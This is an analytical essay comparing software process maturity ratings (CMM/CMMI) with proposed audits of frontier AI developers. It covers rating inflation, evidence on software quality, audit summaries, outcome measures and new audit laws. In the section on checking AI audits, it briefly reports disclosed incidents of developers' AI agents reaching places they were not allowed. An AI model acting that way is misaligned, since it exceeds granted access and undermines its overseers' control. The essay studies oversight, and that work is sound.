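V. Srinivisan, chief executive of the Indian software firm ICICI Infotech, told Koch that "Not even 10 percent of customers ask for the proof of our CMM." This is one executive's estimate for his own firm. Customers who did want proof could not easily check a supplier's claim, because the SEI would not reveal which companies had been appraised. Ron Radice, by then a lead appraiser, had worked with a Chicago company whose offshore supplier claimed level 4 in 2003, though it had never been appraised.

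Some practitioners blamed the buyers. *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO* (2004) argued that customers had created the problem by demanding a number they did not understand. A colleague of Presson's had once asked a company why it felt ready for a level 4 appraisal. Its representative, who did not understand even the principles of level 2, answered, "Because we're profitable!" Presson advised buyers to ask for performance figures, and to ask how fast a company had grown since its appraisal and who had paid the appraiser.

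### How a threshold changes what suppliers do

Suppose a supplier could earn $1 million a year from contracts whose tenders require level 3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 could then earn it up to $1 million more a year, even if its work does not improve. Moving from level 3 to level 4 would win it no more of these contracts, so it would gain only what the better process saves. Suppliers just below the threshold therefore have the most reason to cheat, and they lose most of their reason to improve once they pass it.

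Schaeffer warned in 2005 that some organisations might stop at whatever level customers required, and that companies tended to let their standards slip after reaching it. Nearly all the ratings issued in 2025 were at level 3 or level 5, which fits this account.

When Defense Department programmes were putting CMMI levels in their tenders, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the department had no policy requiring one. But its leaders had earlier encouraged the practice. In a memo of October 1999, reprinted in ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025), J. S. Gansler, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, ordered every contractor developing software for the department's largest programmes to undergo an evaluation. He wrote that full compliance with level 3 of the older CMM was "the Department's goal."

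A contractor that fell short could still qualify by giving the programme manager a plan for removing its weaknesses, so the memo did not strictly require level 3. But a purchasing officer who read that level 3 was the goal could easily have made it a condition of bidding.

Gansler's rule was better than a bare threshold. The evaluation had to cover the business unit that would do the work, and the memo encouraged programmes to reuse existing results if they were no more than two years old. A tender that specifies only "level 3" omits both conditions and the chance to submit a plan.

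### The repairs of 2006 and 2007

The sponsors of CMMI tried to give buyers more than the number. They began with the appraisal disclosure statement, the lead appraiser's record of what the team had examined, which defense programme offices had found too vague to be useful. From November 2006, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the statement had to name the projects and parts of the company covered and give the percentage of projects sampled. A buyer could then see whether the appraisal had covered the division bidding for the contract.

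Contractors that wanted the department to consider a recent appraisal also had to post the statement on a public website, now called the Published Appraisal Results System (PARS). Posting had previously been optional. The SEI had to accept an appraisal before its result could appear there or in a bid, which made false claims easier to catch.

The department also endorsed the capability profile, which gives each process area its own level. *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts*, the 2007 guidebook for buyers, explains that companies could choose whether an appraisal produced a profile or a single maturity level. A buyer whose project depended on many subcontractors could use a profile to see how well a bidder managed subcontractors.

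Elm, Dutton and colleagues (2007) wrote the guidebook to correct unrealistic expectations of what a rating could guarantee. In a 2006 presentation with the same title, Osiecki complained of "level-mania". He noted that the model was more than 700 pages long and that its training was not meant for buyers. The draft outline suggested tying part of a contractor's fee to how well it followed its processes.

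Baldwin (2007), in *CMMI*, a presentation to defence engineers, summarised the guidebook's main advice:

- do not ask for maturity levels in tenders
- ask about the processes that matter most to the programme
- read the disclosure statement
- check after awarding the contract that the supplier is using the processes it promised.

ISACA, which now owns the model, recommends nearly the opposite on the main point. Its handbook for procurement officials offers sample clauses that require level 3 by contract award, or level 5 from the main contractor and level 3 from its subcontractors. ISACA profits from demand for ratings, so it has a reason to recommend thresholds. The handbook does repeat the Defense Department's warning to check that the appraisal covered the division doing the work.

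### What a buyer can look up today

According to ISACA, PARS covers "most but not all" appraisals that led to a rating, because organisations can keep their levels off it. Under the publication policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025), in force since January 2026, the firm that delivered an appraisal can also ask for the listing to be removed indefinitely. A supplier missing from PARS may therefore have a valid rating.

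A buyer who wants the fuller documents has to ask the supplier for them. ISACA recommends that tenders require the appraisal's number and expiry date, the disclosure statement, the final findings, and a report on the company's performance.

Some buyers do check certificates. The CMMI Institute's *False CMMI Certification* (2018) reports that staff who verify bids routinely ask the institute about suspicious ones, especially when the bidder is not on PARS. Most of the false certificates came from companies with no authority to conduct appraisals. Some suppliers had altered real certificates or obtained altered ones. In rarer cases, lead appraisers or their firms had awarded levels to companies that nobody had appraised, and the institute ended their certifications and agreements. The notice gives no totals, so we cannot tell from it whether checking has become more common since Srinivisan's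 estimate. But it suggests that a public list, even an incomplete one, prompts some buyers to ask questions.

California's court administration went beyond asking for documents and commissioned its own appraisal. The Judicial Council of California's *Independent CCMS SCAMPI Appraisal* (2011), the tender for this work, noted that the supplier had already been assessed at level 3 but that the assessment covered the larger company. The administration told bidders to plan for 336 hours of work, which is very little for so large a system. It commissioned the appraisal only after serious quality problems had appeared, so the case is not evidence that buyers routinely check what a rating is based on.

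### An AI Assurance Level could be misread as a safety grade

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) grades only the audit, but a customer who sees "AAL-2" on a developer's website may take it for a mark of safety. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state both the assurance level and the auditor's conclusions. Developers should never advertise the level without the conclusions.

An auditor could also help buyers by producing an equivalent of the capability profile, with a separate conclusion and assurance level for each of misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms. A bank worried about stolen data and a school worried about emotional dependence could then each find the part relevant to them.

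Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI services, particularly for health and defence. A tender could specify the assurance level, the risks covered and the auditor's accreditation. But if it requires only an AAL-2 audit, a developer can qualify with a thorough audit even if the auditors found its safeguards terrible. Developers would also have a reason to press auditors to label a thin audit AAL-2, and no commercial reason to pay for AAL-3.

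In a better tender, the agency would ask for an audit of the system it will use and for the auditor's conclusions about it. As in Gansler's memo, a developer with serious weaknesses could submit a plan to fix them, and the agency could delay using the system until an auditor had confirmed the fixes. Procurement rules would still not cover developers that don't sell to governments.

### What a public audit summary should include

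Customers currently learn about many outside evaluations from system cards, which developers write and which do not always name the evaluator. Readers also need to know what terms the evaluator accepted. METR's reviewers, for example, disclosed that Anthropic could redact or veto their review of the misalignment section of its risk report. Without that disclosure, the review would have been much harder to interpret.

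Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a standard summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. That summary doesn't quite give readers enough to see the audit's limits. Each fact in the table below could be public without exposing much that a developer needs to protect.

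| What the summary should state | What readers may wrongly assume without it | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which systems, versions and risks the auditor examined | That the audit covered the whole company | Technical details of unreleased models |
| Access: what the auditor could see, and for how long | That the auditor looked for a problem and found none | How the secure access worked |
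| Exclusions: what the auditor left out or could not obtain, and why | That the missing part was satisfactory | The withheld material itself |
| Interests: who chose and paid the auditor, and any other ties | That the auditor had nothing to lose by criticising the company | Individuals' exact finances |
| Expiry: the end date, and the changes that would end the findings sooner | That the findings apply to today's system | Settings that would help an attacker |
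| Conclusions: the assurance level, the main findings and any unrepaired weaknesses | That a high assurance level means a safe company | Instructions for exploiting a weakness |

Confidentiality is easiest to justify for the evidence behind these statements. A detailed account of a developer's defences could help someone steal its models, and questions from a biological weapons test may be dangerous to publish. Publication can also make the findings less candid. Software companies asked for vague findings partly because customers might read them, and an AI developer that expects every criticism to become public may tell its auditor less. This is a good reason to keep the full report private, as long as someone outside the company's management reads it.

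Scope is harder to settle because Brundage and colleagues want the public summary to include it, but also say that details of an audit's scope will often be unsuitable for publication. A summary could state, for example, that the auditor examined two of five internal models and did not test whether either would help with biological weapons. That would tell readers what the audit left out without describing the models. If the number of models is secret, the summary should say that the auditor examined only some of them.

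The summary should also mark each redaction, give a general reason for it, such as security or trade secrets, and name who decided on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration when the company and the auditor disagree. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, so that companies cannot improve their results by withholding evidence.

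California's experience is a reason to have the auditor write the summary. Brundage and colleagues would let the company write it if the auditor attests that it is fair. In California, the Administrative Office of the Courts, which was responsible for the case management project, wrote the one-page summary for legislators. It reported the favourable verdict on the software but left out the failure to reach level 3. The courts later abandoned the half-billion-dollar system after many of them rejected it as cumbersome and prone to crashing, according to Courthouse News. Legislators could have compared the summary with the full appraisal online, but readers of an AI audit summary will usually have nothing to compare it with.

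Customers also need one place to find the summaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that lists each developer's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Unlike PARS, the tracker should not let companies choose whether to appear, or let them have unfavourable entries removed. It should also list developers that have had no audit, so customers can tell a missing audit from an unpublished one.

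## Whether a higher rating meant better software

Even a buyer who read an appraisal's full findings learned only how the supplier worked. To expect better software from a higher-rated supplier, the buyer had to accept the CMM's premise that better processes lead to better results. Jay Douglass of the SEI told Koch that a higher level significantly reduced the risk of hiring a supplier, but that software from a level 5 organisation still "might be garbage."

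Highly rated suppliers may do better than others for several reasons. Their processes may improve their software. Well-run firms may also be more likely to seek a rating, so a rating could identify better firms without having improved them. And a rating may bring in business, so that rated firms grow faster even if their software is ordinary.

These effects matter to different people. A buyer can use a rating that only identifies good firms, because the buyer need not care how they became good. A manager deciding whether to spend years on a new process needs to know whether the process itself improves the work. A rating that does nothing except help a supplier win contracts is useful only to that supplier.

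### What people in appraised organisations reported

Some of the early evidence came from the SEI's own staff. *After the Appraisal* (Goldenson and Herbsleb, 1995) surveyed project managers, senior developers and heads of process improvement at organisations in the United States and Canada that had been appraised in 1992 or 1993. The survey received 138 answers about 56 appraisals. Respondents estimated their organisation's current level and rated its performance in six respects.

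At level 1, 39% of respondents called their organisation's ability to meet schedules good or excellent, compared with 80% at level 3. At level 1, 8% called their product quality excellent, compared with almost two-thirds at level 3. Staff morale and productivity were also better at higher levels. The link between level and keeping to budget fell just short of statistical significance, and customer satisfaction dipped at level 2 for no known reason.

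The survey's main weakness is that the same people reported both an organisation's level and its performance, and someone proud of the organisation may have overstated both. Goldenson and Herbsleb checked whether enthusiasts for process improvement gave more favourable answers than developers did, and found almost no difference. But several respondents often described the same organisation, so the 138 answers were not all independent. All the respondents at level 3 worked for government contractors, although level 2 organisations tended to do better than level 1 organisations in other sectors too.

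An appraisal did not guarantee improvement. About a quarter of respondents agreed that nothing much had changed since their appraisal, and 49% reported a lot of disillusionment over the lack of improvement.

Individual companies published more impressive figures. Goldenson and Herbsleb cite a review of 13 organisations in which the benefits of process improvement were between four and almost nine times the cost. Agrawal and Chari, in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, cite a Motorola unit with about 890 defects per million lines of code at level 2 and 126 at level 5, with program lengths converted to a common unit. Companies whose improvement programmes failed had little reason to publish, as Goldenson and Herbsleb recognised, so these cases show what is possible rather than what a typical company achieved.

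### Following one company as its level rose

Researchers can rule out many other explanations by studying a single company over time. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, examined 30 software products from one large information technology firm. Products made at higher maturity levels were higher in quality. The better process took extra effort, but having fewer faults to correct saved more effort than that, so the firm finished products sooner and with less work overall.

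Agrawal and Chari found that a 1% increase in maturity was associated with a 1.589% increase in quality. If the same relationship held over larger changes, moving from level 2 to level 3, a 50% increase in the number, would raise quality by a factor of about 1.9 (1.5^1.589). That estimate should not be taken literally, because the levels are ranks and level 4 does not mean twice the maturity of level 2.

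Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter later examined whether the process prevented serious faults or only trivial ones. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2011) draws on twenty years of records from a company building an inventory system for a major customer. The system grew to 7.7 million lines of code. Over the twenty years the company rose from level 1 to level 5, though it fell back from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year.

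The records covered 7,545 defects. The company or the customer found 6,190 of them before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 afterwards. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or stopped it from doing something it was supposed to do. The company and the customer reviewed each other's classifications, so the company could not label a crash as a minor fault without the customer reviewing it.

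For an average project, each additional rating level was associated with a drop of roughly 3 percentage points in the proportion of defects found before acceptance that were severe, and roughly 14 points in the same proportion for defects found afterwards. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of project. The table gives the estimated proportion of defects found before acceptance that were severe.

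| Kind of project | At level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| With clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

When the customer's requirements were unclear, the company's level made little difference to the severity of the defects found before acceptance. This is plausible, since a team can follow a careful process and still build the wrong thing. A careful process also helps less with a simple program, because developers can keep track of the work without it.

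The share of defects that are severe can fall even when the number of severe defects does not. If a company finds 100 defects in its software, 60 of them severe, and new reviews then turn up 50 more, all cosmetic, the severe share falls from 60% to 40% although there are still 60 severe defects. Harter and colleagues (2011) relied on earlier research to show that the total number of defects had also fallen.

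Other things could also have improved over the twenty years, including the staff's knowledge of the system. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of team experience, staff turnover or team size, and the company used one programming language throughout. The relapse also helps a little to rule out gradual improvement as the explanation, because the share of severe defects was higher when the company's level was lower, rather than declining steadily over time. But defects from the same project shared the same process, so the 7,545 defects provide far fewer independent comparisons.

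The single-firm studies probably also overlap. Harter and Slaughter described products built over 12 years by the systems integration division of an information technology company, and the 2011 data came from the same kind of division at a company followed for 20 years. If both were the same company, its repeated success counts as one case.

At Hewlett-Packard, by contrast, nine years of process improvement cut defects per line of code by a factor of six but critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5, according to Harter and colleagues (2011). Severe defects therefore became a larger share of those that remained. The company had aimed to cut both by a factor of ten. Its programme was not a test of the CMM, but it shows that a large fall in the number of defects can hide a much smaller gain in safety.

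### Projects that all had level 5

Studies of single firms cannot show whether level 5 means the same thing at different firms. Agrawal and Chari studied this question with data on 37 projects, nearly all of them business applications, from four outsourcing firms rated level 5. They measured each project's effort and duration, and the number of defects customers found in the first three months of use.

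Only program size had a detectable effect on these results. A program 1% larger took about 0.6% more effort and had about 0.3% more defects. Staff skill, schedule pressure and changes to the requirements seemed to make no difference, which Agrawal and Chari took as a sign that a highly mature process evens out their effects. A formula based on size alone predicted effort and duration with an average error of about 12%, and defects with an error of about 49%.

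The study had no lower-rated firms for comparison, so it cannot show that level 5 caused this regularity. The firms supplied their own data and picked projects whose size they could easily report. With 37 projects, the analysis could have missed a sizable effect of staff skill. Most of the projects also had clear requirements, with an average of only seven changes after the client had agreed to them, so the sample is little use for judging the effect of unclear requirements.

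The 12% error is probably less impressive than it looks. Agrawal and Chari fitted their formula to the logarithm of effort, and size explained only about two-thirds of the variation in that logarithm. Since the projects differed enormously in size and effort, errors as small as 12% of the actual working days are hardly possible, and the percentages seem to refer to the logarithms. The average logarithm was 7.21, equivalent to about 1,350 person-days. An error of 12% in that number is 0.87, and

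e^0.87 ≈ 2.4.

A project predicted to take 1,350 person-days might then actually take 570 or 3,200. If this reading is right, it is misleading to compare the result with the 36% to 700% errors that the paper quotes for other estimation methods, and the study gives little evidence that level 5 projects are unusually predictable.

*Benchmarking software development productivity* found much more variation among projects at CMMI level 5. It identified 12 projects as best practice and estimated about 50% potential for improving productivity to that standard. The less efficient projects had problems such as changing requirements and unfamiliar technology. A buyer choosing among level 5 suppliers would therefore still have had a lot to find out.

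### Code that an outside company inspected

Companies that count their own defects may find more of them when they start looking harder, a problem that outside inspection avoids. Koch reported a survey in which Reasoning, a company that inspected software automatically, examined 89 applications. On average, Reasoning found no difference in the number of code defects between companies that said they had a CMM level and those that did not. Companies at level 5 had the highest average defect rate.

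Reasoning also sent the code back for repairs and tested it again. Only the code from CMM companies had improved. This fits the model's requirements, since a company with a working process records each fault, assigns someone to fix it and checks that the fix worked. Such a company doesn't necessarily employ better programmers, and it may take on harder programs.

A buyer who accepted a level 5 rating instead of inspecting the code would have gained nothing, on these figures. But a buyer who inspected the code and returned the faults would have been better off with a rated supplier.

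The survey is weak evidence for either conclusion. The companies reported their own levels, which some suppliers were known to exaggerate. Koch did not give the defect rates, the number of applications at each level or how Reasoning chose them. A few bad programs could have raised the average defect rate at level 5. Automatic inspection also finds only certain kinds of coding error, so it will pass a program that has none of them but does the wrong thing. Reasoning sold inspections, so it had an interest in showing that a rating could not replace an inspection.

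### Suppliers who worked below their level

The Defense Department's evidence concerns whether contractors followed the process at all. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the Defense Contract Management Agency had found a mismatch between ratings and performance, but they did not compare highly rated suppliers with lower-rated ones, so a level 5 contractor may still have been a better choice than a level 3 contractor.

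This finding is a reason to trust the rating less, but it is only weak evidence against the process. If a contractor stops holding code reviews once it has the contract, the faults that follow are not evidence that code reviews are ineffective.

Rick Harris, who ran application development at OnStar, a division of General Motors, had similar trouble with a private supplier. A manager from one of OnStar's level 5 outsourcing companies did not know how to write a software test plan, and Harris's staff had to teach him. They also discovered that the supplier had fallen far behind schedule without telling them, although tracking the schedule is a level 2 practice. Harris told Koch that such companies' people and processes had held up under pressure in some cases but not in others.

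### What a rating did for Indian exporters

Research on Indian outsourcing firms comes closest to separating the three effects, though it measures the firms' business results, not their software. *To CMM or Not to CMM?* (Gopal and Gao, 2007) starts from signalling theory, which holds that when buyers know much less than sellers, a good firm benefits from a credible sign of its ability. A certificate can be such a sign if it is too hard or expensive for weak firms to get.

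*Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry* found, using data from 1997 to 2002, that more cost-effective firms and firms that already concentrated on exports were more likely to seek a CMM rating. After firms got the rating, their exports rose significantly, but their cost structure did not improve.

This pattern suggests that good firms sought ratings and that ratings won business. It shows no sign of the savings that Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter had found inside one company. But a firm's accounts are a crude measure of how well it writes software. A better process could have reduced defects without reducing costs, and some of the new exports may have come from customers pleased with the work. Six years is also a short time to look for savings, since the average company took seven years to climb from level 1 to level 5.

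*Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling* found that a rating brought more exports to firms that offered a wide range of services, were based away from clusters of other software companies, or had few rated competitors. The effect of location is consistent with signaling, because buyers probably know less about a firm outside the main centres and have more use for a certificate. The effect of competitors' ratings is harder to interpret, because a rating is worth less as a signal when everyone has one, but a real improvement also wins fewer customers when rivals have made it too.

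Dataquest, an Indian technology magazine, reported that the quality consultant Tom Gilb thought CMM ratings had become a commodity because most Indian software companies had one. He thought companies should compete on the results they produced for customers. Navyug Mohnot, chief executive of the consultancy QAI India, disagreed and credited the industry's focus on quality for export growth of 32% a year. But exports would also have grown if the ratings had reassured buyers without improving anything, so the growth does not settle the disagreement.

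### Why a useful process can leave buyers with a weak guide

The single-firm studies and the Reasoning survey may both be right. A single-firm study compares a company with its own past, while a buyer compares different companies, which vary in talent, experience and the difficulty of their work.

Suppose that each level a company climbs cuts its defects by 20%. Firm A is at level 3 and has 10 defects per thousand lines of code. Firm B writes harder programs and had 20 at level 3. Climbing to level 5 reduced that to 12.8 (20 × 0.8 × 0.8). Firm B has improved a lot, but its code still has more defects per thousand lines than Firm A's.

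The same calculation can be applied to a whole market. Assume again that each level cuts defects by 20%, and that about two-thirds of the firms at any level have between half and twice the typical number of defects for that level. If a buyer picks one level 5 firm and one level 3 firm at random, the level 5 firm will have fewer defects about 68% of the time. That is better than chance, but a buyer who relied on the rating would still choose the wrong firm almost one time in three. If ratings were so inflated that half the level 5 firms really worked at level 3, the 68% would fall to about 59%.

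But good firms tend to seek ratings, and if firms at level 5 were better than average before they sought the rating, a buyer would do better than 68%. This advantage shrinks once a rating becomes a condition of bidding, because every firm that wants the work, good or bad, then has to get one. If a buyer accepts only level 5 suppliers, all the candidates have the same rating, so it cannot help the buyer choose between them.

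There is fairly good evidence that at least one company improved its software as its rating rose, particularly on large and complex projects, and reasonable evidence that ratings brought Indian firms more exports. It is much less certain that a buyer unfamiliar with the industry could have found better software by choosing the supplier with the higher rating.

### Outcomes for checking an AI audit

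Audits of frontier AI developers similarly assume that a developer with sound practices and well-tested safeguards will cause less harm. Researchers could check this assumption by comparing auditors' conclusions about developers with what happens later. The AI Assurance Levels need a separate check because they grade the audit rather than the developer. If AAL-2 audits deserve more confidence than AAL-1 audits, later discoveries should contradict the conclusions of AAL-2 audits less often.

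| Outcome | A fair way to measure it | What could distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Serious incidents in relation to how much people use the system | A careful developer notices and reports more of them |
| Safeguard failures found later | Hours a skilled team needs to get round a safeguard that the auditor judged effective | Changes to the system since the audit; better methods of attack |
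| Security breaches | Confirmed theft or unauthorised access, including by the developer's own AI agents | Undetected thefts; secrecy; differences in how attractive each target is |
| Repairs | Share of reported weaknesses that stay fixed when an independent team tests them again | Fixes that block only the example in the report |

Incidents are the most obvious measure, but also one of the easiest to misread. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their AI agents got into places they were not supposed to be. A developer with poor records might have had the same problem but have nothing to disclose, so a simple count would make it look safer. Regulators could reduce this bias by requiring all developers to keep the same logs and report the same kinds of event.

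Someone also has to decide how serious each incident is. In the twenty-year software study, the developer and the customer checked each other's judgements. For AI, an outside panel could classify incidents without knowing the auditor's conclusions about the developer. It should report severe incidents separately, because at Hewlett-Packard the total number of faults fell much faster than the number of serious ones.

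Researchers can measure safeguard failures before anyone is harmed. An independent team could attack the safeguards of several developers for the same number of hours and record which ones it defeats. The team should attack both the current version of each safeguard and the version that the auditors examined. If the auditors judged a safeguard effective and the team defeats that same version in an afternoon, the auditors probably missed something. If only the current version fails, that suggests the developer changed something important after the audit.

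Security breaches matter a great deal, but researchers can learn little from a single year's record of them. Thieves who copy a model's weights will try not to leave traces, so a developer with no known breaches may have excellent security or poor detection. Hired penetration testers provide more information, because they know when they have got in.

The measure of repairs is based on the second half of the Reasoning survey. An auditor would report weaknesses to the developer, wait an agreed time and have another team retest them. The team should try variations on each weakness, since a developer may block the exact request in the report and leave similar ones working. A developer that fixes problems properly may be a safer choice than one that began with slightly fewer, particularly as new weaknesses will keep appearing.

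Auditors can also forecast how often a model will misbehave in common ways, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. Researchers can score the forecasts after release and, with access to enough records of real use, could compare many forecasts with actual rates for each model within weeks. A good score would show that the auditor can predict ordinary failures, but not that it can predict rare or deliberate ones.

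### Why catastrophes cannot validate a grade

The audits are most needed to prevent disasters, such as the use of a model to make a biological weapon, but disasters are too rare to test them. Suppose that three developers with good audit results each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and three with poor results each have a 1% chance. The grades would then be extremely useful, because they would identify a tenfold difference in risk. But the chance of seeing no catastrophe at any of the six in ten years would be

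0.999^30 × 0.99^30 ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

In that case, a study at the end of the decade would find no difference between the groups. A single catastrophe would not show whether the grades meant anything either, because even if they meant nothing, it would have an even chance of happening at one of the three developers with poor results.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a developer is safe. If six developers each went five years without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as about 9.5% per developer per year, since a risk of that size would produce no catastrophes in 30 company-years about 5% of the time. That risk would be unacceptable, and society should not wait for enough disasters to measure it more precisely.

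Researchers will therefore have to study lesser events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a failed safeguard or an unauthorised agent that nobody noticed. This works only if the lesser events and the catastrophes have similar causes. Frequent rude answers from a chatbot, for example, are little evidence of whether someone could steal its weights. Auditors should explain how each outcome they measure could contribute to a serious harm.

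### What a first study could establish

Audits of frontier AI developers are so new that their grades have almost no track record. The Future of Life Institute has given developers letter grades for their safety practices. A researcher could compare these grades with later incidents, but the comparison would prove very little at present.

One reason is the small number of developers. With six companies, the correlation between grades and outcomes would have to be at least 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make the grades quite informative, a study of six companies would have about one chance in six of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 29 companies, far more than now work at the frontier.

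The other reason is that the same three effects apply. Careful developers may be more willing to agree to audits, so audited companies could have fewer incidents even if the audits changed nothing. A good grade may also attract customers, and more customers mean more chances for something to go wrong. The White House accord reduces the first problem by asking all six signatories to hire an auditor. But the audits may differ too much in scope for their conclusions to be comparable.

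Researchers could learn more by making comparisons within each developer, as the software studies did. An auditor cannot examine all of a developer's safeguards in depth at once, but could immediately audit those whose failure would be most dangerous and take the rest in random order. Once the first half of the rest had been audited and repaired, an independent team could attack both halves without knowing which had been audited.

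If the team defeated 60% of the safeguards still waiting for an audit and 30% of those already audited, the study would need about 42 safeguards in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several developers could supply that many together. Because the draw decides the audit order, more careful teams could not choose to go first, so a clear difference would show that the audits had led to stronger safeguards. A customer would still need a separate comparison to learn which developer's safeguards were the strongest.

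## Audit arrangements for AI developers compared

Nobody has run such a study yet, so anyone choosing an audit arrangement has to judge it by its rules and by how similar rules have worked elsewhere. Five arrangements are in force or under serious discussion: auditors hired under a voluntary pledge, accredited auditors under a public board, licensed verification organisations, certification tied to insurance, and government evaluators.

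Each audit arrangement compared here could repeat the six main failures of software process ratings: narrow scope, outdated results, staged evidence, assessors chosen by the client, no checks on assessors, and ratings only loosely tied to outcomes.

### Auditors that developers hire themselves

Under the White House accord, six developers each hire and pay their own auditor. This arrangement is quick, since the companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas the first audits required by a US state will not begin until 2028. But the commitments Stan lists do not limit what an audit contract may leave out, or stop a developer from replacing an auditor who finds fault.

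Illinois has made a similar arrangement compulsory. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the requirement applies from 1 January 2028 to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

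*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the Illinois audit terms. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need. They must report any conflicts of interest, describe their methods and list everyone who took part. The lead auditor signs the result, and the developer publishes a summary.

These terms go well beyond the accord, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The audit checks compliance with the law, which largely means following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI.

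### Accredited auditors under a public board

Brundage and colleagues want their proposed "auditor of auditors" to oversee private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit. These auditors would follow a standard process but could widen an audit's scope if they found something unexpected. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

No one has set up a board to inspect the auditors of AI developers. The best evidence of how one would work is the record of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors of US public companies. Its inspectors have found many poorly supported audits, but its budget and independence depend on politicians. Such a board could also miss problems that its standards leave out. If the standards don't cover models used only inside the developer, an audit could ignore those models and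 still pass inspection.

Developers would probably still hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, but auditors would still want to be hired again under those terms.

### California's SB 813 and its successors

Governments can also encourage developers to accept audits by offering them legal protection. An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private organisation designated by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

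Immunity from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. If a developer expected lawsuits over a model to cost it $50 million, a certificate that blocked them would be worth up to that much to the developer, however dangerous the model was. If a private certifier approved a model by mistake, people harmed by the model would also lose their chance of compensation.

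The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its backer, the non-profit Fathom, planned to return with a different kind of legal protection. The bill would have created a seven-member state commission by July 2026 to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI.

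The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The signed law drops the commission and gives an existing state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". No developer has to use one. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

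Immunity has also been removed. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." This may be a better incentive than immunity, because the other side's lawyers can attack a careless audit in court, which gives a developer that expects to be sued some reason to hire a careful auditor. The incentive is modest, though, because the clause refers to the audit having taken place and not to its findings.

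The law lists reasons for suspending a verifier, including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Each verifier must also report every year on its methods and funding. But the law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of a verifier's work, so the agency could know how a verifier claims to test models without knowing whether its findings are right.

Other states are trying the idea more cautiously. Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether such a scheme was feasible, and a Minnesota bill would license verifiers.

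The most developed successor is a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It was pending in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* recorded its status. It has two levels of scrutiny, based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the past three years:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework.
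- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending also needs a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report first. The assessment would include models used only inside the company. If the verifier decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a new report. The Commerce Department could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate findings, much like a back-check.

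This bill gives the legal protection to the verifier. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable because a single billion-dollar claim could bankrupt an audit firm. But a verifier that was only careless would pay no damages, though it would risk its licence. Brundage and colleagues prefer protection that depends on whether the auditor followed good practice and that leaves no gap in liability.

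Each developer would choose its own verifier. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that competition would reward good work because no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or more expensive. But a thorough verifier will often be slower and more expensive than a lenient one, so developers would have the same reasons to avoid it that software suppliers had to avoid strict appraisers.

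### Certification tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built a business on insurers' interest in accurate audits. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, including data protection and harm to society.

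*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The company seeking certification first decides which agents to include. AIUC then finds gaps in the company's controls, helps fix them and runs technical tests. An audit of the evidence follows. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to perform these audits.

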